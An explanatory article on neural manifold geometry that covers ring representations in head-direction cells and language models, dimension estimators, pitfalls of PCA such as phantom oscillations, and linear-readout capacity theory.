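# Neural manifold geometry: what the shape of activity reveals about representations in brains and artificial networks

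## What a neural manifold is

Brains represent most things with many neurons at once. Artificial neural networks do the same with many units, which carry numbers in place of firing rates. The joint activity at any moment is a point in an abstract space with one axis per neuron or unit. As the thing being represented changes, this point often moves along a simple curve or surface, called a neural manifold. For example, when a mouse turns its head through a full circle, the activity of certain cells in its brain follows a closed loop in this space, whether or not the cells are physically arranged in a ring. Language models have similar loops for the days of the week.

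### From three neurons to a ring

The firing rate of one neuron at one moment can be plotted as a point on a line, the rates of two neurons as a point on a plane, and the rates of three as a point in three-dimensional space. If the three fire at 20, 5 and 5 spikes per second, the point lies 20 units along the first axis and 5 along each of the others. Westheimer (2026), in *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically*, builds up to the general case in the same way, with the rates of *n* neurons giving a point in a space of *n* dimensions. Distances and angles work in this space as they do in three dimensions, even when *n* is large. Neuroscientists usually call it the state space, and researchers who study artificial networks call it activation space. Similar patterns of activity lie close together in it.

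A manifold for head direction is easy to build by hand. A head-direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular direction, and as the animal turns, activity passes smoothly from cell to cell, as *The Art of Grid Fields* describes for the rat. The cell's tuning curve, which plots its firing rate against direction, is bell-shaped and peaks at the cell's preferred direction. One cell leaves the direction ambiguous, because it fires equally fast when the animal faces 40 degrees to the left or right of the peak. Several cells with different peaks remove the ambiguity.

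Suppose three cells have broad, bell-shaped tuning curves with preferred directions of 0°, 120° and 240°. When the animal faces direction θ, a cell with preferred direction *p* fires at 10 × (1 + cos(θ − *p*)) spikes per second.

| Animal faces | Cell A (prefers 0°) | Cell B (prefers 120°) | Cell C (prefers 240°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 60° | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 120° | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 180° | 0 | 15 | 15 |
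| 240° | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 300° | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Each row is a point in activation space. The three rates in a row always add up to 30, so all the points lie in one tilted plane within the three-dimensional space. They are also all about 12.2 units from the point (10, 10, 10), which is in the same plane. The points therefore lie on a circle, and a full turn of the head moves the state around it once.

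Narrower tuning curves bend the ring out of its plane. With many cells and narrow tuning, only a few cells fire at any one direction, so as the direction changes, the state moves along the axes of one small group of cells and then along those of the next. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) analyses rings from neurons with evenly spaced preferred angles and tuning curves of the same shape. Each ring is a closed curve on the surface of a *D*-dimensional sphere, and is a plain circle only when *D* = 2. Some tuning curves make the loop cross itself. Two different directions then produce the same activity at the crossing, and no later stage could tell them apart from those cells alone. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) shows that adding one neuron can be enough to remove the crossing.

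The ring in this construction follows from the cells' tuning and doesn't require connections between them. As Kriegeskorte and Wei point out, different sets of tuned neurons can produce the same geometry. A population's activity can therefore form a ring because the quantity it encodes is circular. A circuit can also produce a ring when its internal connections restrict activity to certain states. In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) distinguish these two origins and add that both can apply at once. Head-direction cells in mammals are a candidate for both because, according to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, they keep firing without input and follow the animal's turns even in darkness.

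### Curves, flat subspaces and two kinds of dimension

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat up close. A short enough piece of a ring, for example, looks like a straight line. Recorded activity rarely meets that definition. Noise scatters the points, and experiments sample only some of the possible inputs, so the data form a cloud around the supposed curve, as Chung and Abbott (2021) acknowledge in *Neural population geometry*. A looser, workable definition of a neural manifold is a low-dimensional curve or surface that a set of activity patterns lies on or near.

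"Low-dimensional" can refer to a manifold's intrinsic dimension or its embedding dimension, which Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) distinguish in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. It is one for any ring, because the angle is enough. The embedding dimension is the number of straight axes needed to contain the manifold, which is two for a flat ring and three or more for a warped one. In the three-cell example, the activation space has three dimensions, and the ring has an embedding dimension of two and an intrinsic dimension of one. In mice, the head-direction ring is twisted, so its embedding dimension is well above two.

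Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects what information the population carries, and the embedding dimension reflects how the circuit processes it. This is a hypothesis about brains and does not follow from the definitions. The definitions do imply that a population can carry one simple variable even when describing its activity takes many axes.

Neuroscientists use the word "manifold" less consistently. Many apply it to a flat subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent) that holds most of the variance in the data. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* (Fehrman and Meliza, 2025) introduces the term in this sense. Researchers usually find the subspace with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the perpendicular axes along which the data vary most. Bayones and colleagues prefer to call that result a "subspace" and reserve "manifold"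 for a structure that passes three further tests. Its geometry should recur across sessions, animals or splits of the data. It should have curvature or a topological feature, such as a hole, that a linear projection misses. It should also demonstrably constrain the activity.

The stricter usage avoids confusing the ring with the plane that contains it. In the three-cell example, PCA would return the whole plane, including the point (10, 10, 10) at the ring's centre, which no head direction produces. The ring therefore describes the cells' activity much more precisely than the plane does.

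The geometric view grew out of work on population codes, in which neuroscientists read a quantity from many neurons together. In 1982, for example, Georgopoulos and colleagues related the direction of a monkey's arm movement to activity in motor cortex. DiCarlo and Cox, in *Untangling invariant object recognition* (2007), described vision in terms of manifolds. All the views of one object, across changes of position, size and pose, form a sheet of points in activation space. In early visual areas the sheets for different objects are tangled together, and DiCarlo and Cox proposed that later areas untangle them until a flat boundary can separate one object from another. Chung and Abbott combined this with related work on movement, navigation and abstraction into one programme, population geometry, and applied it to both brains and artificial networks. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial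 Neural Networks* (2024) recommended the approach for interpretability, the study of how trained networks work. By 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire was publishing a series of posts on "neural geometry", beginning with *The World Inside Neural Networks*.

### Language models and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In the transformer, the design behind the models discussed here, each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes updates from the vectors and adds them back. A token's vector, as it changes from layer to layer, is called its residual stream. At any layer, the residual stream is a point in an activation space with thousands of axes, and it corresponds to the list of firing rates in a brain.

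The same word gives a different point in every sentence, so researchers often work with centroids, which are average activations over many inputs that share one value of a concept. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) averaged the residual stream over template sentences for each day of the week, then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven centroids. Averaging removes what is peculiar to single sentences, but it also hides the spread. If activations fall into two clusters, their average lies between them, where no activation may ever occur. The fitted curve is also interpolated between centroids, where the seven averages provide no data.

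Most interpretability work has started from the linear representation hypothesis, which uses a simpler shape than a curve. It holds that a model encodes each concept as a single direction in activation space, and that the length along that direction is the strength of the concept. There is considerable evidence for this. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, describes work that found linear representations of place and time, and a "truth direction" that separates true from false statements on many topics. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) splits the hypothesis into two claims, that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that the model's state is a sum of a few such representations from a very large set.

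A circle of weekdays is hard to reconcile with the first part. A single direction would place the seven days along a line, with Monday and Sunday at opposite ends even though they are neighbours in the week. Seven perpendicular directions, one per day, would put every pair of days equally far apart and lose the order. A circle keeps the order but needs two directions together. If Monday is day 0, day *d* lies at (cos(2π*d*/7), sin(2π*d*/7)). Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine, so the sine is needed to tell them apart. The sine alone gives every day a different value but puts the days out of order, with Monday between Thursday and Friday.

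Engels and colleagues call this kind of feature irreducible because no rotation or shift of the axes turns it into two statistically independent features, or two features that never occur together. They propose keeping the second part of the hypothesis but letting each item in the sum occupy a small subspace instead of a line.

The weekday circle is still "linear" in the sense that it lies in a flat plane. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. The circle contradicts the version with one direction per concept but is compatible with a version that requires only a low-dimensional flat subspace.

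### Probes, patching and steering

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a variable out of activations. Engels and colleagues trained a circular probe that maps activations on weekday prompts to the matching points on a unit circle. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Jazayeri and Ostojic similarly warn that although an experimenter can apply a linear decoder to a brain area, there is no prior reason to think that the brain relies on one.

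Patching replaces part of a network's activation with the corresponding part from another input. For example, an experimenter can insert the weekday activation from "Two days from Friday is" while a model is completing "Two days from Monday is". If the answer switches from Wednesday to Sunday, the inserted part carries the information about the day that the model uses to answer.

In steering, researchers move an activation to a chosen position while the model runs and record how the output changes. The position can be one that no input has produced. The path matters when the representation is curved. Goodfire trained a small model on images of a simulated car in a valley and found that the model represented the car's position along a curve in activation space. Steering along the curve moved the predicted car smoothly over the hill, while steering in a straight line between two points on the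 curve produced garbled pictures along the way.

### Four claims about one circle

Saying that a network "represents weekdays as a circle" can mean any of four things. A model might have to answer, for instance, "What day is three days after Friday?"

1. The points form a shape. Activations for the seven days lie on a loop. This claim needs a measurement of the geometry, on data that played no part in finding the loop, and a check that the method would not have produced a loop from anything.

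2. Position on the shape tracks a variable. The angle corresponds to the day, in calendar order. Labelled inputs and a probe tested on new prompts can establish this. To claim in addition that the arc between Friday and Saturday stands for something, such as a time of night, a researcher needs inputs whose activations fall there. Gupta and colleagues also ask that such intermediate positions affect behaviour in the way that intermediate values should.

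3. Later stages read that position. If an experimenter moves the point from Friday to Tuesday and leaves the rest of the activation alone, the answer should change from Monday to Friday. Only an intervention can test this, with equally large changes in other directions as a control. In brains it means perturbing the neurons; Fehrman and Meliza observe that many of the tools for finding manifolds are correlational.

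4. The computation exploits the shape itself. The model would reach Monday by rotating the Friday point three-sevenths of a turn. Support for this claim has to come from tracing the components that do the work and showing that their operation depends on the circle.

The third claim can be true without the fourth, which is easy to miss. Later stages could read Friday off the circle, convert it to the number 5 and add 3 by ordinary arithmetic. Moving the point would then change the answer exactly as before, but any code that kept the seven days distinct would have worked as well as a circle.

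Something similar happens in Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found circles for weekdays and months in its activations, but traced its calendar arithmetic to a general base-10 addition mechanism. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

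## Measuring the shape of activity, and shapes that methods create

A recording of 200 neurons at 5,000 moments gives 5,000 points in 200 dimensions. People can't see a shape such as a ring directly in that many dimensions, so researchers use methods that turn the data into a picture or a number. Each method depends on assumptions about the data, and when those are false, it can miss a shape or produce one that isn't there.

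### Principal components and the participation ratio

PCA takes a table with one row per activity pattern and one column per neuron. It subtracts each neuron's mean and computes the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance along it. PCA ranks the components from largest eigenvalue to smallest.

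In the three-cell ring, each cell's rate has a variance of 50, and each pair of cells has a covariance of −25. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 75, 75 and 0. The two equal eigenvalues correspond to the plane of the ring, and the zero means that activity never leaves that plane.

The participation ratio condenses the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … into one number:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

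If *k* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is *k*. For the ring it is 150² / (75² + 75²) = 2, although the intrinsic dimension is 1. A filled disc also has a ratio of 2, so the ratio can't be used to distinguish it from a ring. An ellipse with variances of 3 and 1 along its axes has a ratio of 1.6. The ratio is best read as the effective number of straight axes along which the data vary.

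Eigenvalues computed from real data are almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to decide which components to treat as meaningful. One option is to shuffle the data many times and repeat the analysis each time. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning* applies PCA to the input settings of a simulated neural circuit and compares each component's share of the variance with the shares from 10,000 shuffled versions of the data.

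Even a component that passes may be only a convenient summary. Fehrman and Meliza contrast two readings of a low-dimensional description. In the descriptive reading, a few coordinates *z* summarize the recorded activity *x* as weighted sums (*z* = *Gx*). In the generative reading, a few hidden factors *z* produce the activity, with added noise (*x* = *Fz* + noise). PCA computes the summary, so researchers need further evidence to claim that hidden factors produce the activity.

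PCA works well when a ring is nearly flat. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex* describes a population whose activity cycles slowly around a ring. The researchers projected the activity onto the first two components and used the angle in that plane as the phase of the cycle. They chose PCA to avoid selecting the extra settings that nonlinear methods require.

### Intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

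To estimate intrinsic dimension, a method has to ignore how the manifold bends. Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, do this by using only the two nearest neighbours of each point. Their estimator, TwoNN, works as follows:

1. For each point, find the distance *r*₁ to its nearest neighbour and *r*₂ to its second nearest.
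2. Compute the ratio μ = *r*₂/*r*₁.
3. Sort the ratios and find, for each value of μ, the fraction *F* of points whose ratio is no larger.
4. Plot −log(1 − *F*) against log μ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension *d*.

The method relies on the fact that, in *d* dimensions, the volume within distance *r* of a point is proportional to *r*^*d*. If the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour, *F*(μ) = 1 − μ^(−*d*), whatever that density is. Setting *F* to one half gives the quick estimate in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026), *d* = log 2 / log μ, where μ is the median ratio. The median is 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions, where the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first.

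Facco and colleagues tested the estimator on 2,500 points from a "Swiss roll", a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and estimated its dimension as 2.01. Outliers made the estimate less accurate. On a 20-dimensional dataset with many extreme values, it was 6.05, and it rose to 22.16 after they dropped the 10% of points with the largest ratios.

Noise makes the estimated dimension depend on scale. Facco and colleagues sampled 50,000 points from a plane and added slight noise in 20 directions. With all the points included, neighbours were close enough for the noise to affect their distances, and the estimate rose above 2. In random subsets of about 1,000 points, the neighbours were farther apart and the estimate levelled off at 2. They recommend looking for such a plateau. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via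 optimal neighbourhood identification*, warn that curvature can also inflate the estimate at large scales. For each point, their method uses the largest neighbourhood in which the density appears constant. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, extend TwoNN to more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

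All these estimators need many irregularly scattered points. TwoNN, for example, would fail on seven weekday centroids spaced evenly around a circle. Each centroid's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so every ratio of their distances is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the estimated dimension is infinite.

### Maps that preserve distances

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) uses the distances between every pair of points to make a map in a few dimensions that preserves those distances as closely as possible. With straight-line distances, classical MDS gives the same map as PCA. A supervised variant fits activations to distances the researcher derives from the labels.

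Isomap, which Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford introduced in 2000, replaces straight-line distances with distances along the manifold. It approximates these by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links between every pair of points, then applies MDS to the route lengths. *Accurate Estimation of the Intrinsic Dimension Using Graph Distances* (Granata and Carnevale, 2016) uses the same approximation to estimate intrinsic dimension.

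Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, illustrate the difference between PCA and Isomap with a line drawing of a dinosaur. The drawing has the same principal components as a featureless cloud, whereas Isomap could recover the single line. But Isomap depends heavily on the links it makes between neighboring points. One stray point between two turns of a Swiss roll can create a shortcut and distort the whole map.

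### Counting holes with persistent homology

Persistent homology counts holes in a set of data points. It surrounds each point with a ball and grows all the balls at the same rate. As the balls begin to overlap, a closed chain of them may surround an empty region, which fills in as they keep growing. The method records the radii at which each hole opens and closes. Researchers treat long-lived holes as features of the shape and short-lived ones as noise.

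For seven points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the hole opens when the balls reach a radius of 0.43 and closes when they reach 1. Seven unrelated points in a space with thousands of axes are all about equally far apart. Holes open between them too, but close after the radius grows by only another 15 per cent.

The output is a count of separate pieces, loops and enclosed voids. A ring has one piece and one loop, a hollow sphere has one piece and one void, and a torus, the shape of grid-cell activity, has one piece, two loops and one void. Bending or stretching a shape doesn't change these counts, so a warped ring still has one loop. However, a few stray points in the middle can close the hole early. The counts also don't identify the variable that changes around the loop.

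Measured shapes also depend on the choice of cells. *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex* analyses responses to stimuli that differ only in their angle of rotation. Groups of cells with different selectivity for orientation and direction gave different representations of the same circle of stimuli. This fits Westheimer's warning that conclusions about a manifold apply only to the sample of neurons it came from.

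### Why narrow tuning misleads linear methods

The three-cell ring is flat because its tuning curves are broad. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, calculated how many axes a ring needs when every cell has the same Gaussian tuning curve and the preferred directions are evenly spaced. The covariance between two cells then depends only on how far apart their preferred directions are, so the principal components are sines and cosines of the direction, with one, two, three and so on cycles per turn. The variance of a component with *p* cycles is proportional to exp(−4π²σ²*p*²), where σ is the width of the tuning curve as a fraction of the full circle.

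This variance falls off slowly when the curves are narrow. The number of components needed for 95 per cent of the variance is about 0.44/σ, which is between four and five when σ is a tenth of the circle and 44 when σ is a hundredth. The participation ratio from the same eigenvalues is about 0.4/σ, or 40 for the narrower curves. The intrinsic dimension is 1 for both widths. For the narrower curves, plotting the first two components after subtracting the mean gives a perfect circle, but these components account for only about 7 per cent of the variance.

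The gap widens quickly when a population encodes several variables. De and Chaudhuri prove that the number of components needed grows at least exponentially with the number of variables. With eight variables and broad Gaussian tuning, capturing 95 per cent of the variance takes more than 600,000 components. They find the same growth when a cell's response is a product of its responses to separate variables, as when attention scales the response to a stimulus.

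The error is probably modest for head-direction cells, which have fairly broad tuning. It can be large for place cells, each of which fires at particular locations that may cover less than 1 per cent of a large environment. In a network model of head direction, *Encoding of interdependent features of head direction and angular head velocity* divides the units into seven groups by tuning width and finds that effective dimensionality rises steadily as tuning narrows.

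A high linear dimension can therefore come from a single bent curve, which a local estimator such as TwoNN can help detect. It can also arise because the manifold itself has many dimensions. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* concludes that visual responses to varied natural images occupy a roughly linear manifold of about 150 dimensions, and finds no truly low-dimensional organisation even for simple gratings.

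### Sinusoids and horseshoes from random walks

De and Chaudhuri's sines and cosines describe a population that forms a ring, but PCA also returns sinusoids for data with no ring. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed random walks, in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. They simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, where the steps are almost perpendicular to one another.

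The principal components of this jagged path are smooth. For a walk of *n* steps, the position along component *k* at time *t* is proportional to cos(π*kt*/*n*), so the first component is half a wave, the second a full wave and the third a wave and a half. Component *k* holds 6/(π²*k*²) of the variance, which is 61 per cent for the first, 15 per cent for the second and 7 per cent for the third. Positions close in time share most of their steps, so their similarity falls off gradually as the time between them grows. Slow waves capture most of the variance in data with this property.

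Plotting one component against another gives a Lissajous curve, the figure that two waves of different frequency trace together. Some of these curves have loops that look like the orbits of a dynamical system. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. This is the arch or "horseshoe" that often appears in data with a natural order, such as by year, when nearby items are more alike than distant ones.

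The participation ratio is also misleading here. The walk's variance shares give a ratio of 2.5, not far above the value for a flat circle, although the path takes a new direction at every step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied plots of how a network's weights change during training and found that the variances for ResNet-50, an image classifier, resembled those of a random walk with drift. A smooth curve in such a plot is therefore weak evidence about how training works.

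A horseshoe can look like a ring with a gap. To tell them apart, researchers can measure the distance in the full activation space between the first and last items. On a ring these items are neighbours, whereas on a random walk they are typically farther apart than any other pair.

### Phantom oscillations from smooth or shifted data

In 2023 Shinn described "phantom oscillations", wave-like components that PCA extracts from data that contain no oscillation. Dyer and Kording explain in their commentary on his work that smoothness in time or space, or shifts between signals, can produce them. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) demonstrated the effect of shifts. He applied PCA to 1,000 randomly shifted copies of one random signal of 250 numbers and obtained sines and cosines.

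Even small shifts can have this effect, as *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows with a simple calculation. Suppose all neurons follow the same brief bump of activity, *z*(*t*), each scaled by its own factor *a*ᵢ. One component is enough to describe them. If neuron *i* responds early by a small time τᵢ, its activity is approximately

*a*ᵢ*z*(*t* + τᵢ) ≈ *a*ᵢ*z*(*t*) + *a*ᵢτᵢ*z*′(*t*)

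PCA now needs a second component for the slope of the bump, *z*′. Plotting the bump against its slope gives a curve that starts at zero, loops once and returns to zero, so a single burst of activity looks like a rotation. These shifts are hard to avoid when researchers pool neurons from separate sessions, because an animal's timing varies. Recording the neurons simultaneously removes that source of misalignment. Averaging can cause the same problem. *How does neural activity encode spontaneous motor behavior in zebrafish larvae* (2020) rejects a version of its analysis that averaged before PCA, because small offsets between two signals had probably produced sinusoidal components.

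*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes a recognisable pattern in phantom oscillations, in which each component has its own frequency and the lower frequencies explain more variance. The paper examines a network trained on nuclear physics data, where the first two components of the proton-number representations separate even numbers from odd ones. Alternation between even and odd is the fastest pattern possible in a sequence of whole numbers, so smoothness alone would not put it in the leading components. However, the comparison is visual, without a statistical test.

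Shuffling the time points is a poor baseline for testing whether neural activity rotates, because it destroys the data's smoothness along with any rotation. Smooth data with no rotation will still differ from the shuffled version. In 2017, Elsayed and Cunningham proposed a stricter baseline of surrogate datasets that preserve the recording's means and covariances across times, neurons and conditions but are otherwise random. Researchers run the same analysis on the real data and on many surrogates, and conclude that a structure goes beyond those means and covariances only if it is stronger in the real data than in nearly all the surrogates. Such a check matters for methods such as jPCA, which fits rotations to data and, as Dyer and Kording note, can find them where none exist.

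Data that contain a ring can still fail the surrogate test. Evenly spaced tuning curves can produce a ring that is already present in the covariances, and the surrogates will then contain it too. Failing the test means only that the covariances already account for any ring in the data.

### Seven averages and a loop

A smooth closed curve can pass through any seven points, so fitting a loop through seven weekday centroids is not by itself evidence that the activity is arranged in a loop. Centroids can also hide most of the scatter. If activations for single prompts scatter by 3 units around a loop of radius 1, averages over 100 prompts scatter by only 0.3. Plotting the individual activations in the same plane shows the scatter that averaging removes.

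The order of the days is better evidence. Ignoring direction and starting point, seven items have 360 possible orders around a loop, so unrelated points have a 1 in 360 chance of falling in calendar order. Four seasons have only three possible orders, so the same test is almost worthless for them. The test is also weaker if a researcher searches for a plane that shows calendar order, because inspecting 20 independent planes gives about a 5 per cent chance of finding it in at least one. The researcher should therefore choose the plane before checking the order, or correct for the number of planes inspected.

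Using the labels to fit a plane is even riskier, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, some linear map will send the centroids for the seven days, if they are in general position, exactly onto a circle in any order. Testing the map on new prompts about the same days doesn't rule this out, because their activations lie near the same centroids. A better check is to fit the map on six days and see whether the seventh lands in the gap between its neighbors.

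Even calendar order in an unsupervised plot leaves one alternative open. Each day might merely resemble its neighbours, like successive positions in a random walk that returns to its start. In many dimensions, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's analysis implies that such a closed walk has a sine and a cosine of equal variance as its first two components. A plot of them shows seven evenly spaced points in calendar order, exactly as for a flat circle. Other measurements separate the two cases:

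| Measurement on seven points | Flat circle | Closed random walk | Unrelated points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in first two components | 100% | 66% | 33% |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Distance between days two apart, relative to neighbouring days | 1.80 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| Distance between days three apart, relative to neighbouring days | 2.25 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

These are ideal values. Sampling error in the centroids moves the figures for a flat circle towards those for unrelated points, so a participation ratio of 4 could come from a closed walk or from a noisy circle. Comparing centroids computed from two halves of the prompts gives an estimate of that error.

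## What geometry implies for a linear readout

A ring or a sheet in activation space is useful to a network only if later stages can extract information from it. The simplest later stage is a linear readout, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. A single neuron can do roughly this with its synapses. In activation space, the readout separates the "yes" points from the "no" points with a flat boundary, or hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The arrangement of the points determines which yes-or-no distinctions a linear readout can make.

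### Counting the labellings of points

Four points in a plane, no two of them on the same line through the origin, can be labelled "yes" or "no" in 2⁴ = 16 ways. A linear readout with a threshold of zero separates the two labels with a line through the origin. As this line rotates by half a turn, it passes each point once, and that point changes sides. The line can therefore split the points in four ways, and swapping "yes" and "no" makes eight labellings. No line through the origin produces the other eight.

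Thomas Cover worked out the general count in 1965. For *P* points in *N* dimensions, *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* gives the number of separable labellings as

*C*(*P*, *N*) = 2 × [C(*P*−1, 0) + C(*P*−1, 1) + … + C(*P*−1, *N*−1)]

where C(*n*, *k*) on the right is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For four points in two dimensions, this is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8. The formula requires only that the points be in general position, meaning that any *N* or fewer of them are linearly independent.

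Dividing by 2^*P* gives the fraction of labellings that are separable. This fraction equals the probability that *P* − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most *N* − 1 heads. When *P* = 2*N*, there are 2*N* − 1 tosses, so either heads or tails must come up at most *N* − 1 times, but not both. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the fraction is one half. In large populations, the fraction drops steeply around *P* = 2*N*, so the limit is two points per dimension. With 100 neurons, a linear readout can produce 99.9 per cent of the labellings of 160 points, half of those of 200 points and only 0.5 per cent of those of 240.

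When there are no more points than dimensions, a linear readout can separate them under any labelling. A linear probe trained on 1,000 prompts in a model with 4,000 dimensions can therefore fit even random labels, so only its accuracy on new prompts is informative.

### From points to manifolds

A category usually produces many points, so a readout that recognises dogs from every angle has to keep the whole dog manifold on one side of its boundary. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* extends the counting argument to this case by giving *P* manifolds random "yes" or "no" labels. The manifold capacity, α, is the largest ratio *P*/*N* at which a linear readout can separate them with high probability.

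The capacity is highest, at 2, when each manifold shrinks to a point. It is lowest when each one expands to fill a flat space of *D* dimensions. The readout's weights must then be perpendicular to all *D* directions, because otherwise its classification would change somewhere on the manifold. The *P* manifolds use up *PD* dimensions and leave *N* − *PD* for separating their centres. Applying Cover's limit to the remaining dimensions gives *P* = 2(*N* − *PD*), or α = 2/(1 + 2*D*). For flat rings, *D* is 2, so the capacity is between 0.4 and 2, and 100 neurons can separate between 40 and 200 rings, depending on their size.

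For sizes in between, the theory uses anchor points. The best boundary is the one with the widest gap between it and the nearest points. Its weights are a weighted sum of anchor points, with at most one from each manifold, usually where the manifold touches the edge of the gap. If the other manifolds move or change labels, the anchor point moves too. Averaging over these changes gives two measures:

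- The manifold radius, *R*, is the root-mean-square distance from the manifold's centre to its anchor points, in units of the centre's distance from the origin.
- The manifold dimension, *D*ₘ, is roughly the number of directions over which the anchor points spread. Formally, it is the average of (**t** · **ŝ**)², where **ŝ** is the unit vector from the centre to the anchor point and **t** is a random Gaussian vector that stands for the influence of the other manifolds.

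*D*ₘ can change with a manifold's size and differs from the intrinsic dimension that TwoNN estimates. One example in the paper is an ellipsoid with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. When the ellipsoid is small relative to its distance from the origin, its manifold dimension is about 14, because the short axes hardly matter. The dimension rises towards 200 as the ellipsoid grows.

A larger radius lowers capacity because the manifold reaches farther towards the boundary. More dimensions lower it because the readout's weights have a component along each direction in which the manifold varies. These components combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so the manifold's farthest point is about *R*√*D*ₘ closer to the boundary than its centre. Separating the manifolds is then like separating their centres with that much room to spare. For manifold dimensions above about 5, this gives the approximation

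α ≈ α₀(*R*√*D*ₘ / √(1 + *R*²))

where α₀(κ) is the capacity for single points that must all be at least κ from the boundary. It is 2 when κ is zero and close to 1/κ² when κ is large.

| Manifold radius | Manifold dimension | *R*√*D*ₘ | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (points) | – | 0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 2 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 0.21 |

Doubling the radius reduces capacity about as much as quadrupling the dimension. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) describes the same trade-off, in which capacity stays constant as long as *R*√*D*ₘ does.

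### Capacity across the layers of image networks

In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) measured these quantities in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which classify objects in photographs. In one analysis, each manifold was the cloud of activations from the highest-scoring images of one class, such as giant pandas. Between the pixels and the last feature layer of AlexNet, the average manifold dimension fell from above 80 to about 20 and the radius from above 1.4 to 0.8. By the approximation above, those changes alone would raise capacity from about 0.02 to 0.11 classes per unit. Capacity in the last layers was about ten times higher than for clouds with no structure.

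Training accounts for most of this improvement. The same architecture with random weights improved very little. When Cohen and colleagues shuffled the images between classes, the geometry stayed the same from layer to layer.

They then altered the manifolds to find out which change mattered most. Replacing each manifold with a ball of the same radius and dimension hardly affected capacity. Balls with the pixel-layer radius but the lower dimension of each later layer reached 90 per cent of the full capacity in early layers and 55 per cent in the last ones. Reducing only the radius had little effect, so the fall in dimension was the main cause of the rise in capacity. The centres of different classes also became less correlated with one another in deeper layers, and randomising their positions raised capacity, especially in early layers.

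These experiments explain why capacity rises, but they don't test whether the network uses it. Cohen and colleagues altered stored activations and recalculated the capacity, without running the network on the altered versions. Capacity measures what a linear readout with ideal weights could extract, which may differ from what the next stage extracts. AlexNet's last feature layer does feed a linear readout, since each output unit takes a weighted sum of that layer's activations, but earlier layers feed into further nonlinear processing. Even the output units perform a different task from the one that defines capacity, because each separates one class from all the others instead of dividing the classes at random.

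High capacity can also mean losing other information. Capacity is greatest when each object's manifold has shrunk to a point, which removes all information about the object's pose. The ring of activity produced by a dog turning around hinders a readout that only has to recognise the dog, but a readout of head direction has to recover position on the ring. Manifold capacity measures performance only on the recognition task, and Cohen and colleagues did not address how to extract pose.

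### Correlated manifolds, and tones in noise

The original theory assumed that manifolds have random positions and orientations, but the manifolds of real categories are often correlated. Those for cats and dogs, for example, may have neighbouring centres, so a random labelling that separates them needs a boundary through a narrow gap. Shared directions of variation can help, because a readout with weights perpendicular to those directions is unaffected by the variation in either category. Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung included such correlations in *Linear classification of neural manifolds with correlated variability*. Chou, Arend and colleagues then applied capacity to data from several species and behaviours, and developed the approach into a framework called GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency).

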